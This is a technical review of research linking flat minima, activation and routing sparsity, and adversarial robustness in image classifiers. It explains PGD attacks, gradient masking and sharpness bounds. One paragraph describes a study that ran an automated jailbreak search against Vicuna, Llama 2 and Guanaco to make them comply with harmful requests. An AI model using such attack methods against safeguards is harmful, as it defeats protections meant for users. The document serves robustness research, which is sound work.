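# Flat minima, sparsity and adversarial robustness in deep networks: the reported links and how well they hold up

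## The three properties and how each is measured

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training sets the weights by reducing the loss, a number that grows with the network's errors on the training examples. The training method, gradient descent, calculates how the loss responds to each weight, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Two networks can finish training with the same near-zero loss and still differ in flatness, sparsity and adversarial robustness. A network is flatter if its loss changes less when its weights change slightly, and sparser if it uses a smaller share of its neurons on each input. It is more adversarially robust if its answers are harder to change with tiny alterations to the input, such as a picture, that are chosen to fool it. Several groups of researchers have argued that these three properties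 tend to occur together.

Most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers, very often on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Whether these findings hold for large language models is mostly an open question.

### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

Szegedy and colleagues introduced adversarial examples in 2014. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of their definition in which the adversarial example for an input x is x + r, where r is the smallest change that alters the predicted class and keeps every pixel in its valid range. A classifier is δ-robust at x if every input within distance δ of x gets the same prediction as x. Experimenters usually set a maximum distance ε instead and count any misclassified input within ε of x as a successful attack.

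Which change is shortest depends on how one measures length. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The L-infinity size of a change is the largest change to any one of them, so a budget of 8/255 lets every number move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The L2 size is the Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares. With an L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can change one colour value of one pixel by half its range, or all 3,072 values by about 2.3 brightness steps each. A change of 8/255 to every value has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times that budget. A robustness figure therefore means little without the norm and the size of the budget.

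Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues published in 2017, is the standard way to look for adversarial examples. The attack starts at the image or at a random point near it and computes the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels. It then takes a small step that raises the loss. For L-infinity, the step changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. If the step leaves the allowed region, the attack projects the image back to the nearest point in that region. It repeats this process, typically for ten to a hundred steps.

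Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. It is always an upper bound, since a better attack might have caused more misclassifications. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack in 2020 to tighten the bound. It runs several attacks in turn, including versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and one attack that uses no gradients, and counts an image as robust only if they all fail.

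The usual defence is adversarial training, which attacks each batch of training images, normally with PGD, and updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. It minimizes the adversarial loss, which is the average, over training examples, of the highest loss the attack can find within the budget. With a ten-step attack, each update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one. This is one reason why it would be useful to achieve robustness with less computation through flatness or sparsity.

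Attacks can only show fragility. Proving robustness requires something like a Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change that a function allows. Suppose the score of the correct class leads the runner-up by 3, and the Lipschitz constant of that lead is 10. Then no input change of L2 length below 0.3 can flip the prediction. For deep networks, the provable constants are usually far too large to be useful, so many arguments rely on the input gradient instead, which describes only very small changes. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that both quantities depend on the units of the input. Storing pixels as 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides the input gradient by 255 without making the network any more robust.

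### Gradient masking

PGD uses the gradient of the loss to search for adversarial examples, so it can fail when that gradient is zero. For example, multiplying a trained classifier's output scores by 1,000 changes neither its predictions nor its adversarial examples. But the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, now gives the predicted class a probability of 1 to within the computer's precision. The loss and its gradient are then zero on nearly all correctly classified images. PGD has no gradient to use on those images, so the measured robust accuracy rises almost to the accuracy on clean images, although the network is no more robust than before.

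This is gradient masking, in which a network appears robust because the attack's gradients carry no information. Other causes are random components, functions that are flat almost everywhere, and discrete choices that make the output jump. Some ways of making a network sparse have the same features. An inactive neuron passes back no gradient, and a rule that keeps only the few largest activations is a discrete choice. When a sparse network resists PGD, it may have fewer adversarial examples, or PGD may be failing to find them.

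The gradients are misleading if an attack without gradients succeeds where PGD fails, or if PGD still fails with an L-infinity budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image into uniform grey. AutoAttack handles scaled-up scores well because one of its loss functions does not change when all the scores are multiplied by the same factor. It can still fail against a defence that obstructs attacks in an unusual way. Testing such a defence properly requires an adaptive attack, which the experimenter designs for that particular defence, for instance by replacing a discontinuous step with a smooth function when computing gradients. A gain of a few points under PGD alone is weak evidence of robustness if the network makes discrete choices internally.

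### Sharpness

At a minimum of the loss L the gradient with respect to the weights w is zero, so for a small change δ the loss is approximately

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss for every pair of weights. The largest eigenvalue of H is the curvature in the steepest direction: a step of length ρ raises the loss by at most ½ρ² times that eigenvalue. The trace of H, the sum of its diagonal, is also the sum of all its eigenvalues. It describes the average case, since independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation ρ on every weight raises the loss by about ½ρ² times the trace. One can also skip the derivatives, perturb the weights and record the rise in loss, either the worst within some radius or the mean over random draws.

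Which of two networks is flatter can depend on whether sharpness is measured by the Hessian's largest eigenvalue or by its trace. For example, one network's Hessian might have one eigenvalue of 100 and 999 eigenvalues of 0.1, while another's has 1,000 eigenvalues of 1. The second network is a hundred times flatter by the largest eigenvalue but five times sharper by the trace, which is 1,000 compared with about 200 for the first.

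Finding the largest rise in loss within a radius is the same kind of problem as attacking an image, except that you perturb the weights instead of the pixels. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues solve it with Auto-PGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack, in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023).

### The same function, fifty times sharper

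All these measures can change even when the function a network computes does not, a defect that Dinh and colleagues made famous. It arises in networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10, so one can multiply the weights of one layer by 10 and divide those of the next by 10 without changing the function.

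The smallest case is a network with one hidden neuron, f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x). The only training example is x = 1 with target 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both fit the example perfectly.

| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output at x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second derivative for w₁ | 1 | 0.01 |
| Second derivative for w₂ | 1 | 100 |
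| Hessian trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 2 | 100.01 |
| Loss after adding 0.1 to w₂ | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Trace with each weight's square as a factor | 2 | 2 |

In general, multiplying the first layer by α and dividing the second by α divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by α² and multiplies the second layer's block by α². Since α can be any positive number, rescaling any minimum with a non-zero Hessian can make its largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large without changing the function the network computes. The volume of the connected region in which the loss stays nearly constant cannot rank minima by flatness either. Dinh and colleagues prove that, in these networks, this volume is infinite around every minimum without an all-zero layer.

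The twins compute the same function of the input, so they share every adversarial example, and the same neurons are inactive in both. Raw sharpness therefore cannot by itself determine robustness or activation sparsity. It could still correlate with them among ordinarily trained networks if training rarely produces such lopsided twins, and much of the empirical work relies on that.

The common fix is to measure weight changes relative to the size of the weights. Adaptive sharpness, from Kwon and colleagues (2021), allows each weight to change in proportion to its magnitude. The last row of the table gives the average-case version for small perturbations. Relative sharpness, which Walter and colleagues take from Petzka and colleagues, multiplies the Hessian trace of one layer by that layer's squared weight norm. For the second layer of the toy network, it is 1 both before and after rescaling.

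The product is more sensitive to rescaling than the weight-by-weight version, though. Suppose the last layer has two inputs, each equal to 1 and each with outgoing weights of norm 1. Multiplying the first input by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged. But the squared weight norm falls from 2 to 1.01 and the squared norm of the inputs rises from 2 to 101, so relative sharpness rises about 25-fold.

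*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) keeps raw sharpness and adds a penalty on the weight norm. The sum is not invariant either, but minimizing it in the toy case would lead a learner to (1, 1) rather than (10, 0.1).

Relative sharpness also depends on the network's confidence. For the last layer and the usual cross-entropy loss, Walter and colleagues derive relative sharpness on a single example in closed form. It is the squared weight norm, times the squared length of the layer's input, times the sum over classes of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the class. Multiplying the last layer by 1,000, as before, increases the squared norm a millionfold, but p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, so relative sharpness falls to zero. The same scaling left PGD without a gradient, so a careless experimenter would record the network as both flatter and more robust,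 even though its predicted class was unchanged on every input. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that adaptive sharpness is also sensitive to scale, and they normalize the output scores before measuring it.

### How well sharpness tracks generalization

Researchers first became interested in flatness as a predictor of generalization, meaning performance on examples outside the training set. Generalization is different from robustness, but researchers use the same flatness measures to study both, and test error is much easier to measure than robust accuracy. If flatness is a poor predictor even of generalization, a correlation with robustness in a single set of networks deserves some suspicion.

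Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether ranking networks by scale-invariant sharpness matches ranking them by test error, using a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for none and −1 for a reversed order. Among 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was close to zero or negative. Among 72 image classifiers built on the pretrained CLIP model, the flatter ones did consistently worse on shifted data such as sketches. Among 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with only the random seed changed, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

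The curvature formulas apply at a minimum, which large models often don't reach in training. So the team trained 200 ResNet-18 networks, a standard convolutional design, and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter networks performed better. When the groups were pooled, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the output scores were normalized. For the transformers, it fell as low as −0.68. Sharpness did track the learning rate, but raising it helps in some settings and hurts in others.

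Later results are mostly discouraging too. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from matched starting points. The plain network reached 72.0% test accuracy and had a sharpness of 35 on the fuller form of Petzka's measure. With data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a method that lowers the loss at the worst nearby setting of the weights, test accuracy rose to 90.8% and sharpness to 4,971. Accuracy on images with noise, compression artefacts and similar corruptions also rose, from 58.6% to 71.4%, though Mason-Williams and colleagues call this average-case robustness, not adversarial robustness.

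Differences in confidence probably account for part of that gap in sharpness. The plain network fits its training set completely, while the augmented one reportedly reaches about 97.7% training accuracy, and its less certain predictions raise p(1 − p). The comparison with SAM alone is fairer because training accuracy stays near 100%. In that comparison, sharpness roughly doubles, from 35 to 75, and test accuracy rises to 79.4%. Sharpness and test accuracy still rise together, contrary to the flatness view, but the increase in sharpness is far smaller than with augmentation.

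In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026), Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter language model GPT-2 on WikiText-2 under a range of settings. With the AdamW optimizer, a larger maximum eigenvalue, meaning a sharper model, correlated strongly with a smaller gap between training and test loss. A measure built from all the eigenvalues tracked the gap better. A theoretical paper, *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025), shows that flat minima can generalize poorly even in convex problems, which are much simpler than neural networks.

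Other evidence supports a link between flatness and generalization. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a measure based on the entropy of the Hessian and reports that it correlates strongly with generalization, though the measure's inventors ran those tests themselves. A result on grokking, the sudden and late onset of generalization in some small networks, is more persuasive because it involves an intervention. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) reports that networks took much longer to generalize when experimenters steered them away from flat solutions. Flatness seems to matter in some families of networks under some measures, but nobody has found a measure that works for all of them.

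### Three things called sparsity

Weight sparsity means that most weights are zero. If we prune a layer of a million weights by deleting the 900,000 smallest, the layer is 90% sparse, and the same 100,000 connections remain for every input.

Activation sparsity means that most neurons output zero on a given input. Suppose four ReLU neurons receive −1.2, 0.7, −0.3 and −2.0. They output 0, 0.7, 0 and 0, so the layer is 75% sparse on this input, even if all its weights are non-zero. Another input may activate a different neuron. Derivative sparsity is a related property, in which most neurons' activation functions have zero slope at the values they receive. In a ReLU layer, the neurons with zero slope are the same ones that output zero, but an activation function that levels off at a value other than zero can have zero slope and a non-zero output.

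Routing sparsity occurs in mixture-of-experts layers, where a router selects some of several subnetworks (the experts) to process each input. If the router picks two of eight experts, the other six do no computation on that input. All the weights and activations in the two chosen experts can still be non-zero.

A result about one kind of sparsity can't be assumed to hold for another. The three kinds are easy to confuse because they all save computation and papers often report sparsity as a single percentage. Their risks of gradient masking also differ, because pruning leaves a fixed network with ordinary gradients, while a router makes the output jump when it switches experts.

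### The claims

The pairwise claims, with some of the people behind them, are these:

- Flat weights make a network robust to small input changes. Wu and colleagues (2020) helped to establish flatness as a sign of robustness, and Wei and colleagues (2023) reported gains from SAM without adversarial training. Walter and colleagues argue that the protection is only local.
- Among adversarially trained networks, those whose adversarial loss is flat in the weights are more robust on new images (Stutz and colleagues, 2021).
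- The pull of training towards flat minima makes activations sparse, and sparse activations make the loss less sensitive to changes in the hidden features (Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*).
- Routing each input to a few experts affects robustness (Puigcerver and colleagues, 2022).
- Pruning changes robustness and flatness, for better or worse depending on whom one asks.

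Peng and colleagues connect all three properties in a single account. They name as their main inspiration the mixture-of-experts study by Puigcerver and colleagues, who built sparsity into the architecture and examined the robustness that came with it. Peng and colleagues work in the opposite direction, starting from flatness and robustness and trying to derive sparsity.

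## How flat weights limit the effect of small input changes

A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely change the loss. An adversarial attack changes the input instead, but the two kinds of change are related because networks multiply inputs by weights. If a small change to an image has the same effect on that product as a small change to the weights, a network at a flat minimum should also tolerate the change to the image.

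### Turning an input change into a weight change

Suppose a single linear layer multiplies an input x by a weight matrix w, and an attacker adds d to the input. The output becomes w(x + d) = wx + wd. A different weight matrix would produce the same output from the original input:

w′ = w + (wd)xᵀ / ‖x‖², which gives w′x = wx + wd.

The double bars stand for length. The difference between w′ and w has size ‖wd‖/‖x‖, which is at most ‖w‖ · ‖d‖/‖x‖. Changing the input by 1% of its length therefore corresponds to changing the weights by at most 1% of their size. A mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, with all 3,072 numbers equal to 0.5, has a length of about 27.7, so an L2 attack of size 0.5 changes the image by 1.8% of its length.

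Walter and colleagues open their paper with a version of this argument and warn that it oversimplifies networks with nonlinear layers. Even for one layer, the argument has a gap, because w′ reproduces the attack on only one image and also changes the outputs for all the others. Flatness usually concerns the average loss over the training set. If w′ raises the average over 50,000 training images by 0.001, the loss on the attacked image could have risen by 50 while the others stayed the same. Average flatness therefore protects a typical image far better than the worst one.

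In a deep network, the input change also passes through nonlinear functions, so no single weight matrix accounts for the whole effect. One can still apply the argument to the first layer, whose weights multiply the raw input, or to the last layer, whose weights multiply the features from the earlier layers.

### The first-layer inequality

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, start from the first layer. They write the network as f(W₁x, W₂), where W₁ holds the first-layer weights and W₂ all the others. Let g be the derivative of the output with respect to the vector W₁x. The chain rule then gives two gradients that share the factor g:

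- The gradient for the first-layer weights is gxᵀ, which has size ‖g‖ · ‖x‖.
- The gradient for the input is W₁ᵀg, which has size at most ‖W₁‖ · ‖g‖.

Eliminating ‖g‖ gives

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖∇_W₁ f‖ / ‖x‖.

So if small changes to the first-layer weights barely change the output, small changes to the input barely change it either, as long as those weights are not very large and the input is not very small. The inequality holds for any network that begins by multiplying its input by weights, including convolutional networks and transformers.

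To bring in flatness, Ma and Ying assume that the loss is half the squared error and that the network fits every training example exactly. The Hessian for one example is then the product of the output's weight gradient with itself, plus a term proportional to the error, which is zero. The Hessian trace is therefore the average squared length of the weight gradient, and it follows that

average of ‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / smallest ‖x‖²) × Hessian trace.

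This step loosens the bound, because the Hessian trace includes all the weights, not only those in the first layer. The two-weight network from the previous section, f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), shows the effect. At x = 1, its squared slope is 1 for every pair of weights whose product is 1. With weights (1, 1), the trace and the bound on the squared slope are both 2. With (10, 0.1), the trace is 100.01 and the bound is about 10,001. With (0.1, 10), the trace is again 100.01, but the bound is 1.0001, so one of the sharp networks has the tightest bound of the three.

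Ma and Ying reply that training rarely produces such lopsided weights. In ReLU networks, gradient descent with a small learning rate keeps the difference in size between neighbouring layers almost constant, so layers that start out balanced stay balanced. They checked this on a fully connected network trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The average norm of W₁ rose from 1.03 to 2.26 over the first 20,000 steps and then barely changed, reaching 2.27 after 50,000.

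The inequality shows that small weight gradients imply small input gradients, but a network can have small input gradients and still have a loss that is sharp in the weights. Walter and colleagues cite Kanai and colleagues (2023), who concluded that training for smoothness in the input often makes the loss less flat in the weights.

### Why stochastic gradient descent favours smooth functions

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each update from a small random batch of training examples. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature h in some direction, a step with learning rate η that uses the gradient over all the examples multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, the distance grows with every step and training cannot settle there. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore rules out minima with a curvature above 20 in any direction.

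Ma and Ying extend this reasoning to random batches. They call a minimum linearly stable of order k if the k-th moments of the weights' deviations stay bounded when one approximates the loss by a quadratic. At such a minimum, every single weight wⱼ satisfies

average of (∂f/∂wⱼ)²ᵏ ≤ 2ᵏ Bᵏ⁻¹ / ηᵏ,

where B is the batch size. For k = 1, the limit is 2/η. For higher orders, smaller batches tighten it too. Combining this result with the first-layer inequality, Ma and Ying prove that when an input lies within a small distance δ of a training example, the output differs by at most a constant times δ. They present this as a guarantee of adversarial robustness.

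The theorem assumes that the network has a single output, the loss is the squared error, the network fits the training data exactly, and the minimum is linearly stable of order k. It also assumes that slight changes to the weights increase the weight gradients by at most a fixed factor C, apart from a small allowance. The guarantee covers only inputs near training examples, and the distance it covers shrinks as the norm of W₁ grows.

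The constant is also very large. For k = 1 it contains the factor 2√(nw/η), where n is the number of training examples, w the number of weights and η the learning rate. With 50,000 examples, a million weights and a learning rate of 0.1, that factor is about 1.4 million. Higher values of k reduce the dependence on n and w but require the assumption that higher moments are stable too. The theorem is more useful for the direction of the effect (larger learning rates give smoother functions) than as a certificate for a real network.

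The experiments support that direction. Ma and Ying trained a fully connected network on FashionMNIST and the convolutional network VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate and batch size. In each trained network, they compared the typical sizes of the weight gradient and the input gradient. The two sizes correlated strongly, and both tended to be small after training with large learning rates and small batches. These comparisons used gradients at the training examples, so they are weak evidence of how the networks would fare under a strong attack on new images.

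The inequality also does not fully explain the correlation. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) notes that the factor ‖W₁‖/‖x‖ can differ between networks, so a network with a smaller Hessian trace does not necessarily have a smaller bound. The paper extends the result to networks with several outputs and derives alternative bounds that are more stable during training because they use the weights of all the linear layers.

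Averaging over examples also weakens the limit that flatness puts on the weights, and this problem gets worse in higher dimensions. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) studies networks with one hidden layer and describes "neural shattering", where many neurons fire on only a few training examples. A neuron that fires on one of 512 examples adds only 1/512 of its squared gradient to the average, so it can have large weights while the minimum stays flat. In experiments with five input dimensions, raising the learning rate increased the share of neurons that fired on a small subset of the data, and gradient descent enlarged the weights of the neurons that stayed active. The function can then be steep around those few examples, and an attacker can exploit that steepness.

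*Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026), on networks that process graphs, makes a looser argument. It considers a weight change of size ρ and an input change of size r that raise the loss equally. If the output changes at rate L_w with the weights and L_x with the input, then L_w ρ ≈ L_x r. The paper concludes that training with a larger ρ enlarges the safe input radius r. But the equation gives r ≈ (L_w/L_x)ρ, so at a fixed ρ and L_x, a flatter network, with a smaller L_w, would have a smaller r. Linking flatness to robustness also requires a reason why a small L_w should make L_x small, such as the first-layer inequality.

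### From the last layer to a safe radius

Walter and colleagues instead start from the last layer of the network. They consider classifiers with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. They divide the network into a feature extractor φ, everything before the last layer, and the last-layer weights w. The scores are wφ(x), and p are the softmax probabilities.

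The second derivatives of this loss with respect to the scores form the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, whose trace is the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes. The scores are linear in w, so taking derivatives with respect to the weights instead only brings in products of features. This gives the closed form of relative sharpness mentioned in the previous section:

κ = ‖w‖² × Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) × ‖φ(x)‖².

The true label does not appear in the formula, so two images with the same predicted probabilities and the same feature norm have the same relative sharpness, even if the network classifies only one of them correctly.

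To connect κ to attacks, Walter and colleagues adapt an argument from Petzka and colleagues' *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020). It runs as follows:

1. The attacker moves the image x by at most δ to a new image ξ. If φ has Lipschitz constant L, the features move by at most Lδ.
2. One can write the new features as φ(ξ) = φ(x) + ΔAφ(x), where A is an orthogonal matrix, such as a rotation. If the original features have length at least r, then Δ is at most Lδ/r.
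3. The last layer is linear, so wφ(ξ) = (w + ΔwA)φ(x). The attack on the image has become a change to the last-layer weights.
4. A Taylor expansion in the weights has a first-order term, which Walter and colleagues drop because the network is at a minimum. The second-order term is at most ½Δ²κ, and they bound what remains using the third derivatives.

For k classes, m features and images scaled to length at most 1, they arrive at

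rise in loss ≤ (L²κ / 2r²) δ² + (kmL⁶ / 24r³) δ³.

This is their Proposition 8. If one can tolerate a rise in loss of ε, solving for δ gives a safe radius. While the term with κ dominates, that radius is roughly (r/L)√(2ε/κ), so a network with a quarter of the sharpness has twice the radius. As κ approaches zero, only the cubic term is left, and the radius levels off at

(r/L) × (24ε / kmL³)^(1/3).

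Even a perfectly flat network would thus have a limited guarantee, and the limit depends heavily on the feature extractor. With 10 classes, 512 features, r = 1 and L = 10, the radius levels off at about 0.0015 for images of length at most 1. This takes ε = 0.69, the rise from zero loss at which the probability of the correct class falls to one half. Doubling L divides the limiting radius by four. Walter and colleagues say they don't intend the bound as a tight guarantee.

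*The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, gave the same loss bound but not the levelling-off limit. It concluded more optimistically that flatter weights would improve robustness if the function was smooth.

The argument uses only the last layer, a choice Walter and colleagues justify for ReLU networks. A ReLU is linear except at the points where a neuron switches on or off, so it adds no curvature elsewhere. The curvature comes from the loss and is multiplied back through the layers. If it is zero at the output, it is also zero in every earlier layer's block of the Hessian. They note that this doesn't hold for transformers, because attention, which combines information from different parts of the input, can add curvature of its own.

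As a check, the researchers used 500 images to estimate relative sharpness in the last five layers of WideResNet-28-4, a convolutional network. As an attack progressed, sharpness rose and then fell in all five layers, but it was much higher in the earlier ones. Measuring only the last layer therefore seems to capture the pattern but not the network's highest sharpness.

### Making a trained network flatter by multiplication

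Walter and colleagues tested the theory by changing the sharpness of trained networks. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples and multiplied only its last-layer weights by a factor s between 0.25 and 50. They attacked the original network (s = 1) with 25 steps of PGD, each of L2 length 0.001, for a total budget of 0.025. They then measured the loss of every rescaled network along the same attack paths.

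With larger factors, the loss rose less during the attack, and with the largest it hardly rose on most images. On a typical path, the loss climbed steadily from the first step at s = 0.5, but at s = 50 it stayed almost constant for much of the path and then rose sharply. Walter and colleagues call the region before this sharp rise a basin. Images with lower relative sharpness at the start had wider basins, though this relation was weaker on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

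These results agree with the theory about changes in the loss, but none of the rescaled networks is any harder to fool. As with the thousandfold scaling in the previous section, every version gives every image the same label, so the smallest change that flips a label is the same at s = 0.25 and s = 50. (If the last layer also adds a constant to each score, one has to multiply those constants as well.)

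The loss behaves differently because cross-entropy is almost zero once the correct class is far ahead. Suppose there are two classes, and along an attack path the correct class's logit goes from 2 above the other to 1 below it. The loss rises from 0.13 to 1.31. Multiplying the logits by 50 makes the lead go from 100 to −50, but the label still flips at the same point on the path. The loss now stays near zero until the lead is almost gone, then climbs to 50.

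Relative sharpness can change a lot in the process. The table shows two examples in a two-class network before and after multiplying the scores by 5. The margin is the predicted class's score minus the other class's score.

| | Margin 2 | Margin 2, scores × 5 | Margin 0.5 | Margin 0.5, scores × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin after scaling | 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Probability of the predicted class | 0.881 | 0.99995 | 0.622 | 0.924 |
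| Sum of p(1 − p) | 0.210 | 0.000091 | 0.470 | 0.140 |
| Squared weight norm, compared with the original | 1 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Relative sharpness, in units of the original ‖w‖²‖φ‖² | 0.210 | 0.0023 | 0.470 | 3.51 |

For the example with margin 2, relative sharpness falls about 92-fold, although the decision boundary, where the two scores are equal, does not move. For the example with margin 0.5, the same multiplication raises relative sharpness about 7.5-fold, because the squared weight norm grows faster than p(1 − p) shrinks. With two classes, scaling up increases relative sharpness until the margin reaches about 2.4 and decreases it after that. Scaling up therefore makes a network flatter only on images it already classifies with some confidence.

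The attack in this experiment was also very weak. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 change of 0.025 changes each pixel value by about a ninth of one brightness step, which rounding to whole steps would erase. The usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of up to about 1.74, roughly 70 times as much. The unscaled ResNet-18 correctly classified about 93% of clean test images, 90.33% under the weak attack, and 0% under ten steps of L-infinity PGD at 8/255.

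When Walter and colleagues ran that stronger attack directly on networks with larger factors, accuracy under attack rose to 93% at s = 100. The rise was due to gradient masking, and every adversarial example they had made at s = 1 also fooled the scaled networks.

### The ridge and the uncanny valley

Walter and colleagues also measured relative sharpness along the path of an attack. They attacked ordinary classifiers with ten steps of L-infinity PGD at 8/255 and recorded the image after every step. On CIFAR-10, sharpness peaked around the third step and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising until it levelled off. The adversarial examples ended in very flat regions where the network was confidently wrong, which the team named the uncanny valley. All four architectures tested, including ResNet-18 and VGG-11, showed the same pattern. On CIFAR-100, the clean images already lay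 in fairly sharp regions, but the attacks still ended in flat ones.

The 2024 version left open why these valleys exist. The closed form of relative sharpness largely explains them. With two classes, the sum of p(1 − p) is largest at the decision boundary, where both probabilities are 0.5 and the sum is also 0.5. When either class has a probability of 0.99, the sum is 0.0198, about 25 times smaller. An attack that moves an image from a confident correct prediction to a confident wrong one has to pass through uncertain predictions, where sharpness peaks. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label flips, so the wrong prediction becomes more confident and sharpness falls again.

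Adversarial training changes how far an attack has to go to reach a flat region. In *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-4 against L-infinity attacks with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Attacks on networks trained with larger budgets reached peak sharpness later. For networks trained with budgets above 5/255, a 20-step attack with a budget of 12/255 stayed in the sharp region, but a 50-step attack with a budget of 24/255 reached flat regions in these networks too.

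Walter and colleagues report weaker evidence for language models in the same paper. They attacked three open models with seven billion parameters each, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco, using a method from Zou and colleagues (2023) that searches for text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. They used 100 requests and 100 rounds of search. On average, Vicuna's prompts moved into sharper regions and then slowly into flatter ones. Guanaco's prompts followed this pattern more weakly, and Llama 2's stayed in comparatively sharp regions, though sharpness rose and then fell for some individual prompts on each model. Walter and colleagues suggest that stronger attacks would reach flat regions more often. The result is hard to interpret because their argument for relying on the last layer fails for transformers.

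They also tried to use the valley to detect attacks. A single threshold on relative sharpness separated clean from adversarial CIFAR-10 images with about 92% accuracy for WideResNet-28-4. They call this result preliminary and did not compare it with other detectors. An attacker who knew about the threshold could try to stop at a point where the network is about as confident as it is on a clean image, so the detector would need testing against adaptive attacks before anyone relied on it.

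### Where the published bound breaks down

Scaling also exposes an error in Proposition 8. Suppose an image has an adversarial example at a fixed distance. As the last-layer weights are multiplied by larger factors, κ goes to zero and the bound approaches a finite value, because the cubic term does not contain w. But the loss on the adversarial example grows without limit, because the wrong class's lead keeps increasing.

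A small example shows the conflict. Suppose the features are the two input numbers themselves, so that L = 1, and the two class scores are 100 and −100 times the second number. The inputs (0.995, 0.1) and (0.995, −0.1) both have length 1 and lie 0.2 apart, but the network puts them in different classes. Relative sharpness at the first point is about 0.00008, so under Proposition 8 the loss can rise by at most about 0.0013. If both points belong to the class the network assigns to the first, the loss rises by 20.

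The error is in the proof's bound on the remainder of the Taylor expansion. The weight change ΔwA has size Δ‖w‖, but the proof bounds the remainder as if the change had size Δ. Restoring the missing factor of ‖w‖ multiplies the cubic term by ‖w‖³. The safe radius then shrinks as the last layer's weights grow, instead of levelling off.

Dropping the first-order term is also questionable. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of different examples cancel out, but the gradient for a single example need not be zero, and with cross-entropy it never is at finite weights. For a two-class example with probability 0.99, the limit on the first-order term is larger than the ½Δ²κ term whenever Δ‖w‖‖φ‖ is below about 1.4. The slope of the loss may therefore matter more than its curvature for very small attacks.

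*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) makes a different criticism of the robustness certificate. The certificate uses a simplified product that is an upper bound on Petzka's full measure. Unlike the full measure, this product changes when one rescales individual neurons, as in the 25-fold example in the previous section. The certificate can therefore differ between two sets of weights that compute the same function and have the same adversarial examples.

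### Confidence and what flatness secures

The link between flatness and confidence holds for more than one measure of flatness. Walter and colleagues argue that, as a network becomes more confident, the Hessian with respect to the last-layer weights goes to zero for most common classification losses, including cross-entropy and the squared error on probabilities. Their proof does not cover label smoothing, which trains the network to leave some probability for the other classes. Relative sharpness multiplies the Hessian by a power of the weight norm, but this cannot undo the exponential shrinkage from scaling up the scores.

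Researchers studying generalization had already met this problem. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, showed that under cross-entropy, networks with low loss and large weights tend to look flat. Penalizing large weights made solutions sharper even though they generalized better, in models ranging from logistic regression to wide residual networks. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, propose a different measure, based on a softened version of the Hessian's rank, which they find reliably estimates the gap between training and test performance as long as the model is not overconfident. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* finds the same confidence term in the curvature of convolutional layers, where it multiplies a term for the geometry of the image patches.

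Walter and colleagues conclude from their results that flatness gives a network local but not global robustness. Flatness at an image means that the loss changes slowly in some neighbourhood of that image, and flatter networks have wider basins of this kind. They state that the basins are still too narrow to prevent label flips in practice, and that the loss rises very quickly beyond the edges. They argue that for a network to stay robust further out, its loss would have to curve sharply away from the region where real data lie.

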